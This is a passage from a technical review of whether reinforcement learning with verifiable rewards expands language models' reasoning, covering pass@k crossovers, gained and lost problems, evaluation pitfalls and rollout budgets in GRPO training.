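*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where variety alone could explain the base model's lead. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 100% at k = 256, compared with 90.6% after GRPO. Random guessing would score almost 100% with that many attempts, so the base model's higher score isn't evidence of better reasoning.

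Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. However, a higher temperature adds randomness to every token, including those in routine arithmetic, and may not bring back a method that the model has almost stopped using.

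Some critics of the study accept that RL re-weights existing solutions but argue that this is a gain in capability. Because a base model gives almost any text some probability, any improvement can be called re-weighting if k is large enough. A correct solution that turns up once in 300 attempts is little use to someone who can't check 300 answers. If training makes the model produce it on the first try, that person can now solve a problem they couldn't solve before.

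This is a good argument for pass@1 as a measure of usefulness, and Yue and colleagues also call RLVR highly useful in practice, but they question how far it can improve a model. If RL can only make a model reliably solve problems that the base model already solves within a few hundred attempts, the gains should stop once it solves them all reliably, and further progress will need better base models or a different kind of training.

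Critics reply that even this limited kind of improvement can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It completes the task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. To match one attempt by the trained model, the base model needs five attempts on a single step but about 465,000 on the whole task.

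The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that skills learned on short problems carry over to long tasks. RL on the full task would hardly get started, because a group of eight rollouts would almost never contain a success. Improving reliability also can't produce a step that the base model never takes. Most of the study's benchmarks are short, self-contained problems, so they provide little evidence for or against this argument.

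Critics also doubted that a few hundred training steps on narrow data could represent commercial RL. They pointed to competitive programming, where OpenAI's o3 did better with 50 submissions than the earlier o1 did with 10,000. But o3 may have started from a better base model, so the comparison doesn't show what RL added.

### How training can lose rare solutions

Liu proves that if each problem had its own model and training followed the exact average reward, no success rate would fall. The losses must therefore come from sharing one network across many problems, or from chance when each problem gets only a few rollouts.

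One explanation is that the model's outputs become less diverse, sometimes before RL begins. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for 1 to 5.8 passes through the same data, then applied GRPO. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 before RL from 15.1% to 18.7% but cut the model's entropy by nearly half. It also lowered the highest pass@10 reached during RL from 80.6% to 48.1%.

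A fuller evaluation after training, with 128 samples per problem, showed a much smaller difference in pass@10 (59.7% against 55.3%). DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did about equally well after RL regardless of how much fine-tuning it had received. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict a poor result.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that RLVR mainly harms performance on problems the base model rarely solves. Groups of eight rollouts on these problems often contain no success, so GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce. Updates from other problems also make the model's outputs less varied overall. The correct method may therefore become too rare to sample before training has ever rewarded it, so that the model keeps using a wrong one.

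To test this, Zhou changed how GRPO treats such problems. If at least one of eight samples from the original base model is correct, the problem gets ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise, a penalty keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. Zhou compared this method, called base anchoring, with ordinary GRPO in three runs each, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The other two trained versions had one run each:

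| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with base anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| GRPO with a penalty on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO without the protected problems | 26.7% | 70.5% |

Leaving out the protected problems recovered part of the loss, and anchoring them recovered more. These results support the idea that ordinary training drives out rare correct solutions, but the experiment covered only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

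Yang found models committing to wrong answers in this way on some hard problems but not others. The base model for ProRL-1.5B solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none. Problems like the second made up only 2% to 3% of those the base model had solved, but they accounted for the whole loss in pass@k at large k.

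On these problems, the trained models almost always finished their responses normally but kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. Even when Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, it still failed on most of the problems.

The distribution of wrong answers may explain why training can raise the probability of a correct answer on one problem and lower it on another that is equally hard. Suppose the correct answer to each has a probability of 10%, and training squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If one wrong answer has 60% and thirty others have 1% each, the correct answer falls to about 3%. If ninety wrong answers have 1% each, it rises to about 53%. Rewarding correct answers works against the drop in the first case, but only if a correct answer appears among the rollouts.

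Yao and colleagues propose that the reasoning boundary shrinks early in training and can expand later. They analyze a choice between tokens, which can stand for different methods. If each reward counts relative to the average, their formula for the expected change in a token's score simplifies to

learning rate × the token's probability × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a common method has a probability of 50% and gives correct answers 60% of the time, a rare method has a probability of 0.1% and is correct 90% of the time, and a useless method has a probability of 49.9% and is never correct. At first, the common method's score rises about 250 times as fast as the rare method's. Once the useless method has almost disappeared, the average reward is about 60%, so the common method no longer has an advantage. The rare method is still better than average and begins to gain.

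The later stage happens only if the rare method earns more reward than the common one. When both always give correct answers, a reward of 1 or 0 doesn't favor either. The rare method must also keep appearing in some rollouts.

Tests of this account give mixed results. After GRPO, Yao and colleagues' Qwen model beat its base model on AIME 2024 at k = 256, by 73.3% to 66.7%, a difference of only two problems. On AIME 2025 the two tied at 46.7%, while a variant trained only on below-average rollouts reached 66.7%, which suggests that a different update rule can preserve more rare solutions. But in Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, pass@256 kept falling up to the last measurement, and ProRL-1.5B still had a crossover even though its developers planned an unusually long training run.

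### Checks for a fair comparison

Differences in the test conditions can create or hide a crossover, even when both models face the same problems.

**Prompt format.** Base models often present answers in the wrong format or fail to stop. In Yang's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, compared with 2% for its SimpleRL-Zoo version. The trained model led by 26 points at k = 1, and part of that lead probably came from learning to stop. Giving both models the same prompt is a sensible starting point, but a prompt used in RL training may favor the trained model. Evaluators can also try a few prompts, including some with worked examples, and choose the best for each model on a separate set of problems.

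Yue and colleagues found that the base model did worse at temperatures above 1, while the RL-trained model's performance changed little. Using the same temperature for both can therefore put either model at a disadvantage. The best temperature also depends on k, so evaluators should tune it for each model at the values of k they care about, using problems that aren't in the test set.

**Length limits.** Base models often write longer answers, so a low limit tends to cut off more of theirs. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

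| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported |

Raising the limits above 8,000 tokens removed more than half of the trained model's lead. A low limit can also favor the base model. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two RL-trained models had more answers cut off than their base model did and scored lower at every k up to 64. Equal limits are therefore necessary but not enough. The limit should also be high enough that few answers from either model reach it, and evaluators should report how many do.

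**Number of problems.** Crossovers often depend on a few percent of the problems, so a small benchmark can miss them. For a loss like DeepScaleR's at 16,000 tokens, Yang estimated an 88% chance of detecting it with 4,000 problems and 128 samples per problem from each model. Dividing the same number of samples among 1,000 problems would lower the chance to 49%. The problems should also be absent from the RL training data, since the trained model may otherwise have learned their answers.

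### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these studies used open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics or programming for a few hundred to about a thousand steps. Yue and colleagues described their tests of larger models as preliminary. Yang's two clearest crossovers were in 1.5B models, and neither of the 7B models in the same test had one. These are too few models to show that crossovers become rarer as models get larger, and the 7B models were also trained differently.

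Frontier AI systems solved open mathematical problems in 2026. These results don't show how much RL contributed, because the systems also benefit from larger base models, other kinds of training and much more computation per problem. Measuring this would require running each system's base model on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts.

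## Checking whether training made unsolved problems solvable

A pass@k curve can't show which problems a model solves. If RL makes ten problems solvable and ten others unsolvable, the curve may not move. An evaluator has to compare the two models problem by problem to see both changes.

### Counting gains and losses

The evaluator draws k samples per problem from each model under the same settings, counts a problem as solved if at least one sample is correct, and sorts the problems into four groups:

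| | Trained model solves it | Trained model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | Kept | Lost |
| Base model doesn't | Gained | Never solved |

The change in pass@k is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total number of problems. In *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 of 50 language questions before RL and 12 after, but only ten were the same. It gained two and lost two, so the change was zero.

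They applied the procedure to several RL-trained models. For most models, they drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on logic, science, programming and facts. For OLMo-2-1B, they used only mathematics problems, with 256 samples each.

| RL-trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B (version 2) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
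| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained, although most problems were in the kept group. RL can still make a large difference within that group. On a hard set of graph-coloring puzzles, where connected points must get different colors, the first version of ProRL-1.5B solved 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model. Both models solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts.

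By contrast, the base model overtook ProRL with enough attempts on leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals. With one attempt, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4%. ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and stayed there up to 1,024, while the base model rose to 40%. Since the answers are short numbers, some of the base model's successes after many attempts may have been lucky guesses.

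The number of problems that count as gained depends on k. On graphs with 20 points, ProRL solved every puzzle within eight attempts. The base model solved 25% within 128 attempts and 90% within 4,096. About three-quarters of these puzzles would therefore count as gained at k = 128, but only a tenth at k = 4,096.

Answer formats can also create false gains. Wu and colleagues found that the base model often wrote puzzle answers in a form the verifier rejected, such as a fraction in typesetting code. They clarified the prompts and made answer extraction more flexible before counting solved problems. Without these changes, some of ProRL's gains would have come only from learning the format.

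They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in two ways on the same problems. On OlympiadBench, the model gained 49 problems and lost 25 with supervised fine-tuning, while it gained 25 and lost 61 with DAPO, an RL method related to GRPO. So further training doesn't have to make a model like this lose as many problems as it did with DAPO, though supervised fine-tuning has the advantage of written solutions to learn from.

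### Why an unchanged model can appear to improve

Some problems end up in the unsolved group only by chance. If the base model's success rate on a problem is 0.001, there is a 36% chance that 1,024 samples contain no success. A second run of 1,024 samples from the same model would then have a 64% chance of "newly solving" the problem. Even if training had halved the success rate, the trained model would still have a 40% chance of solving it.

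For an unchanged model and two runs of k samples each, the earlier formula for failing first and succeeding later becomes

(1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(2k)

This difference is pass@2k minus pass@k. The expected number of false gains on a benchmark is therefore the number of extra problems the base model would be expected to solve if k were doubled. If the base model's pass@k curve is still rising at the chosen k, some of the gains will be false.

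The remedy is to sample the base model again:

1. Draw k samples per problem from the base model and list the problems it doesn't solve.
2. For each problem on the list, draw k new samples from the base model and k from the trained model.
3. Compare how many problems each model solves, using only the new samples.

If the trained model solves 35 of the 100 problems on the list and the base model solves 20 of them on its second run, the evidence supports a net improvement of only about 15 problems rather than 35. Losses, meaning problems the base model solved but the trained model didn't, need the same control, because the base model will also fail to repeat some of its successes.

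When a benchmark includes problems regardless of whether the base model solved them, a model that training left unchanged would be as likely to gain a problem by luck as to lose one. ProRL's 48 gains against 175 losses are far outside what chance would produce. Phi4-Reason-Plus's 16 gains against 23 losses could be chance, which would give a difference at least that large about a third of the time. OLMo's 83 against 104 could also be chance.

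### An exact test for a single problem

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* uses a test that needs no estimate of the success rate. Suppose the base model has no successes in 256 samples and the trained model has c successes in another 256. If training didn't change the success rate, the c successes are equally likely to be at any c of the 512 positions. There are C(512, c) possible sets of positions, and C(256, c) of them lie entirely in the trained model's half. The probability that all the successes come from the trained model is therefore

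C(256, c) / C(512, c)

| Successes after training | Probability if nothing changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.7% |

For a problem chosen in advance, a gain needs at least five successes to be significant at the 5% level and at least seven at the 1% level. A simple correction to keep the chance of any false positive among 265 problems below 5% would require 13 successes.

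The test misses many small but real improvements. If training raises p from zero to 0.5%, the trained model has only a 1% chance of getting five or more successes in 256 samples. Drawing more samples from the base model helps. Suppose the base model fails all 1,024 times and the trained model gets two successes in 256 samples. If training changed nothing, the probability that both successes would come from the trained model is C(256, 2)/C(1280, 2), or 4.0%.

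### Gains and losses over one training run

The overtraining study applied this test to a training run that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The run consisted of 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 problems in AIME 2025, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench.

| | Gained at epoch 2 | Gained at epoch 20 | Lost at epoch 20 |
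|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 70 of 265 | 38 of 265 | 152 of 711 |
| Solved at least twice by the successful model | 27 | 17 | 91 |
| Solved at least five times by the successful model | 3 | 3 | 32 |

By epoch 20, the model had lost 114 more problems than it had gained, which lowered pass@256 by 11.7 points. According to the paper, RL does make new problems solvable, but larger losses hide the gains.

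The losses are well supported. If nothing had changed and very low success rates were spread evenly, about half of all apparent gains or losses would involve two or more successes, and about 6% would involve five or more. Of the losses, 60% involved two or more successes and 21% involved five or more. For the gains at epoch 2, the shares were 39% and 4%, so the success counts alone are little evidence that the gains were more than luck.

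The number of gains is better evidence. In the study's base-model scores, raising k from 128 to 256 added about 38 solved problems across the three benchmarks. If the curve kept flattening, another doubling would add around 30, so about that many false gains should be expected. There were 70 gains at epoch 2, about twice the expected number, and 38 at epoch 20, which is close to it. This estimate is rough, partly because the scores imply about 211 unsolved problems instead of 265, so the answers were probably checked differently.

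The study also reports that 134 of the 265 problems became solvable at one or more of six checkpoints, including 68 at two checkpoints in a row. It argues that repeated gains are hard to attribute to a single lucky sample. But all six comparisons use the same first evaluation of the base model. If p stays at 0.004 throughout, the base model has a 36% chance of failing the problem in that evaluation, and each later checkpoint has a 64% chance of solving it. Repeated gains would therefore be common even if training had changed nothing.

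This is moderate evidence that RL made some problems solvable early in training, but weak evidence that those gains lasted. Some of the 38 gains may be real, since training that made rare successes rarer would also have produced fewer lucky gains. A second set of 256 base-model samples on the 265 problems would have given a much clearer answer.

### Does most training have no effect on pass@256?

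The study attributes the losses to updates on problems where pass@256 is already close to 1. If one of eight rollouts succeeds, the observed success rate is 1/8, and at that rate the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 10^−15. Raising the success rate further can improve pass@1 but leaves pass@256 almost unchanged. The study calls such updates overtraining because they make the model's outputs less varied without expanding what it can solve.

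The conclusion holds for most plausible success rates, even though one success in eight doesn't prove that p is 1/8. If we start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, the expected pass@256 after one success in eight is 99.9%. If we instead start with a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, which puts far more weight on very hard problems, it is still 98%.

As the run went on, more of its training was on problems the model already solved almost every time. The share of training problems with seven or eight successes in eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. After epoch 5, the success rate on training problems kept rising, from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on MATH-500 leveled off at around 72%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

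To test the explanation, the researchers trained separate models, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current eight rollouts. The model trained on problems with zero successes ended with a higher pass@256 than the base model on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. The researchers used the same reasoning to develop a method that skips updates on problems the model already solves often enough.

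Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group of eight failures. These runs instead gave each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so training lowered the probability of the sampled wrong answers. That moves probability to other answers, some of which may be correct.

This experiment is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects pass@256, but it doesn't establish that the model learned new methods. Penalizing common wrong answers makes the outputs more varied, which can raise pass@256 by itself. The model may also already have been able to solve most of the zero-success problems. If its pass@256 on a problem is 99%, it still has an 87% chance of failing all eight rollouts.

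The saturation argument also treats each training problem separately, but the benchmarks contain different problems from the training set. Practice on problems a model can already solve might help it solve ones it can't. One of Zhou's results suggests this, because training slightly raised pass@256 even when the training set excluded the problems that the base model had failed eight times. That was a single run on a different model and benchmark, but it is a reason to doubt that training on already solvable problems can never expand what a model solves.

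### MATH-Beyond

Another approach is to build a benchmark from problems that base models fail. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started MATH-Beyond with 53,682 problems from two RL training collections. They removed problems with formats that answer checkers handle badly, then kept only those that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B failed to solve in 16 attempts. They took a random sample of these and, to check the reference answers, kept only problems where o4-mini-high or GPT-5-Mini reached the same answer. They also removed problems that appeared in standard benchmarks, which left 184.

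They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The full benchmark consists of the 181 problems that at least one model failed. All 11 base models failed 41 of these, which form the core set, and all 21 models failed 13. GPT-5 rated the problems as not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, the paper reports the share of its base model's unsolved problems that the trained model can solve. The table converts these shares to counts. The losses are calculated from the number of problems each model left unsolved, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

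| Trained model | Training | Unsolved by base model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL | 115 | 6 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B (version 1) | RL | 115 | 9 | 31 |
| ProRL-1.5B (version 2) | RL | 115 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | RL | 99 | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 | 13 |

Luck could explain most of the gains in the three 1.5B models. Their base model solved 66 of the 181 problems within 1,024 attempts, and the researchers found that the number solved rose roughly with the logarithm of k. If the 66 successes built up evenly over the ten doublings from 1 to 1,024, another 1,024 attempts by the base model would solve six or seven more problems. A similar estimate for Skywork's base model gives about eight, so some of Skywork's 21 gains probably came from training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork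 did better because its training used a higher temperature and controlled entropy, which encourages exploration, but they didn't test these features separately.

The two Qwen3 models learned from a stronger model's long solutions and gained far more solvable problems than they lost. Models of this size can therefore solve these problems. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL, since the base models and training data also differed.

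Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users to evaluate the base model again before training, which provides the control that the published rates lack. A benchmark made only of one model's failures also can't show whether training made that model worse at problems it could already solve. If a method enabled the model to solve ten problems in the benchmark but made it fail a hundred others, the results would show only the improvement.

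### Tasks on which the base model scores zero

On computer-generated tasks, the difference between the two models can be much larger than luck could explain. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to solve pictured mazes by writing the exact sequence of moves (up, down, left or right). The training mazes needed at most five moves. The reward gave partial credit for each correct move before the first mistake, so the model could learn without reaching the goal.

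The last column below adds a chance baseline from a program that is given the path length, does not use the picture, and moves at random without ever turning straight back.

| Moves needed | Base model, pass@1,024 | Trained model, pass@1 | Trained model, pass@1,024 | Random program, pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 29.9% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 7.6% | 100% | 96% |
| 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 41% | 65% |
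| 7 | 0% | 0.2% | 14% | 30% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

At five moves there are only 324 paths without a reversal, so a score of zero after 1,024 attempts means the base model was doing much worse than chance. It was probably repeating the same kind of mistake, and training may have corrected that mistake without teaching a new way to plan. Shen and colleagues instead take the zeros as evidence that the base model could not produce correct paths, and the trained model's successes as new abilities.

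The trained model's pass@1 is more convincing. The model solved 7.6% of the five-move mazes on the first attempt, compared with 0.3% for the random program. It also planned shorter routes on real maps it had not trained on. On trail maps, where a score of 1 is the shortest route, its average score improved from 2.29 to 1.47, compared with an average of 1.90 after supervised training on the same mazes.

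Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, avoided easy guesses by checking whole solutions. In one task, models had to choose the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. When only the size of the set was checked, a number no larger than 16, the base model scored almost 100% at pass@256. When the exact set was required, the base model scored 14% and the RL-trained model scored 64%.

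On their other task, finding the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers, RL with a reward for the final answer improved the answers but not the sequences. Simple features of the list, such as its length and its longest run of increases, also predicted the trained model's answers but not the base model's, which suggests that RL had taught the model shortcuts for estimating the answer.

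*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence of expansion. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colored patterns they carry. The researchers invented a new programming notation for the puzzles, so models couldn't have seen solutions in it during pre-training. In one family of puzzles, a program has to accept patterns that contain a particular sequence of colors.

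Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles with 128 attempts each. Training with a reward only for programs that passed every test also got nowhere. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in stages:

1. They first rewarded the share of tests a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs.
2. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.
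3. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the final model solved all 100 test puzzles.

Neither luck nor selection can explain a change from 0% to 100%. If the base model had the same success rate on every test puzzle, 12,800 failures would put that rate below about 0.02%. Passing a full set of tests by guessing is also hard. Part of the improvement may have come from learning the notation, and a prompt with worked examples might have helped the base model too. Even so, RL enabled the model to reliably solve puzzles that it had been practically unable to solve.

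The experiment also shows why such results are rare in ordinary RL training. The model could earn partial credit before it could write a complete program, whereas most mathematics verifiers check only the final answer. In DELTA's other tests, on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and some new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

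### Combining skills the model already has

A model may be able to do each step of a problem but not combine them. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, reports that RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that this can depend on earlier supervised training. Its RL training problems were chains of three to five small calculations, each using the result of the one before. RL greatly improved results on these chains if the supervised training had included two-part examples. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part alone.

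The results also depend on which problems are used for RL. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and in almost all cases they failed when a problem required two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practicing separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

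Models can combine skills into solutions whose structure never appeared in training. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes that were absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some deep, one-sided ones. Pass@k alone would not have revealed these patterns, because it records only whether a model found a solution, not how the solution was built.

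## How the rollout budget limits what RL can learn from

When a verifier only marks final answers right or wrong, RL can't reinforce a correct solution until the model produces one. GRPO also needs a failed rollout in the same group for comparison. Whether a problem contributes to training therefore depends on how many rollouts each group contains, how often training returns to the problem and how long each rollout can run.

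### Why identical rewards give no gradient

A gradient is the direction in which an update moves the model's parameters. Li and colleagues write GRPO's gradient for one problem as a sum over its N rollouts:

g = the sum over j of c × (r_j − r̄) × ∇log π(y_j)

Here r_j is the reward of rollout y_j, r̄ is the group's average reward, and ∇log π(y_j) is the direction that makes the rollout more probable. The factor c is 1/(σ + 0.000001), where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and the small constant prevents division by zero.

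Every reward is 0 if all rollouts fail and 1 if all succeed. In both cases, each reward equals the average, so r_j − r̄ is zero for every rollout and g is zero, even though the factor c rises to a million. A higher learning rate can't help, because it only multiplies g. The model can still change through updates from other problems, or through the penalty that some versions of GRPO add to keep it close to its starting point.

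A mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, does give a gradient. All N rollouts succeed with probability p^N and all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

We can also ask how many rollouts it takes, on average, to see both outcomes. The first rollout succeeds with probability p, and the next failure then takes 1/(1 − p) more rollouts on average. If the first rollout fails, the next success takes 1/p more. The expected total is 1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p, which simplifies to

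1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

| Success rate p | Chance of a mixed group, N = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, N = 32 | Average rollouts until both outcomes appear | Rollouts for a 90% chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | nearly 100% | 3 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 96.6% | 10 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 100 | 229 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1,000 | 2,301 |

The figures for p = 0.9 are the same as those for p = 0.1, because GRPO needs both a success and a failure, and failures are as rare at p = 0.9 as successes are at p = 0.1. The average wait is slightly longer when rollouts come in separate groups, since GRPO only compares rollouts within the same group. At p = 0.01, it takes an average of about 13 groups of eight, or 104 rollouts, to get a group with both a success and a failure.

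### How many rollouts go to waste

Li and colleagues measured the share of rollouts that contributed a gradient while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each step used 256 problems with eight rollouts each. The share stayed below 60%. During the first pass through the problems, the proportion of groups in which all eight rollouts failed peaked near 95%. Later, groups in which all eight succeeded became common, while about a fifth of groups still failed completely. By step 1,000, only about 20% of rollouts contributed a gradient.

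Most of a stronger model's rollouts are wasted on problems that are too easy. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar et al., 2026) drew eight samples from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on each of about 78,000 mathematics problems. The model succeeded every time on 81.5% of the problems and failed every time on 6.3%, leaving 12.2% with mixed results. For a weaker model, difficult problems are the larger concern. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half of the DAPO-Math-17K problems within 32 attempts.

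A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 per attempt fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so a group of eight failures doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem. The same problem may well give a useful group on the next pass.

### The length limit is part of the budget

A rollout that reaches the length limit before giving an answer earns no reward, even if its reasoning up to that point is correct. The success rate in training is therefore the chance that a rollout finishes within the limit multiplied by the chance that a finished answer is correct.

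Lu and colleagues measured the effect on a subset of their problems that excluded any that GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, always solved. gpt-oss-120b failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of these problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and on 10.6% with a limit of 64,000. Raising the limit therefore eliminated about two-thirds of the apparent failures without any training.

With a fixed token budget, allowing longer rollouts means sampling fewer of them. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time with a limit of 64,000 tokens, but only a tenth of its correct solutions fit within 16,000. The shorter limit cuts the success rate to 2%. Eight long rollouts use as many tokens as 32 short ones if all run to the limit. The eight long rollouts have an 83% chance of forming a mixed group, compared with 48% for the 32 short ones. If the success rate were 2% at either limit, the 32 short rollouts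 would be the better choice, because the eight long ones would have only a 15% chance.

A tight limit can also lead training to reward shorter answers, because the successes in a mixed group may differ from the failures mainly in having finished in time. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published RL-trained models with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of reasoning. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished accounted for 82% of the changes in pass@1.

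Yang then raised the token limit for the starting models on the problems where RL had helped the models finish more often and score higher. On the problems selected at 4,000 tokens, the starting models had scored 44% and the RL-trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. On the problems selected at 8,000 tokens, the higher limit raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, still below the RL-trained models' 65%. Most of the apparent new ability at the tight limits was therefore the ability to answer in fewer tokens, which is useful when tokens are limited but doesn't mean the model can solve more problems.

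Qu and colleagues found that problems that are hard only because of the token limit usually pose little difficulty for RL, since the model can learn to shorten its reasoning. They therefore called a problem hard only if the model failed all 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

### Matching pass@k to the attempts in training

If training makes E passes through its problems with N rollouts per problem in each pass, the model attempts every problem E × N times. As long as p, its chance of solving a given problem on one attempt, doesn't change, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^(E × N), which is pass@k at k = E × N. The base model's pass@k at that k, averaged over the training problems, is therefore the share of problems we would expect the model to solve at least once during training.

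*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* uses 20 training passes with eight rollouts per problem in each pass, so each problem gets 160 attempts. For a problem with p = 0.001, there is an 85% chance that all 160 attempts fail, yet pass@1,024 is 64%. An evaluation with 1,024 samples would probably count the problem as solvable, but the training run would probably never reward a solution to it.

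| Attempts at each problem | Success rate that gives a 50% chance of any success | Chance of any success at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 2.6% | 3% |
| About 114 (the run measured by Li and colleagues) | 0.6% | 11% |
| 160 (20 passes with eight rollouts) | 0.4% | 15% |
| 1,024 (a large evaluation) | 0.07% | 64% |

Pass@k is therefore most useful for deciding whether a set of problems suits a planned run when k is the number of attempts the run can make at each problem. A much larger k overstates how many problems RL can learn from directly. The evaluation should use the training problems, with the same temperature and length limit as the run, because a longer limit would also inflate the estimate.

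Even this value may be too optimistic, since a single success may not be enough for the model to learn to solve the problem. At p = 0.01, pass@1,024 is practically 100% and there is an 80% chance that 160 attempts include a success, but the expected number of mixed groups over all 20 passes is only 1.5. Later updates on other problems may undo the effect of one or two groups.

### Updating on groups that all fail

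Some RL methods still change the model when every rollout in a group fails. One option, used in the overtraining study, is to give each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average. Another is to subtract the average reward of the whole batch. If successes earn 1, failures earn 0 and 40% of the rollouts in a batch succeed, each failure then scores −0.4, even if its own group contains no success.

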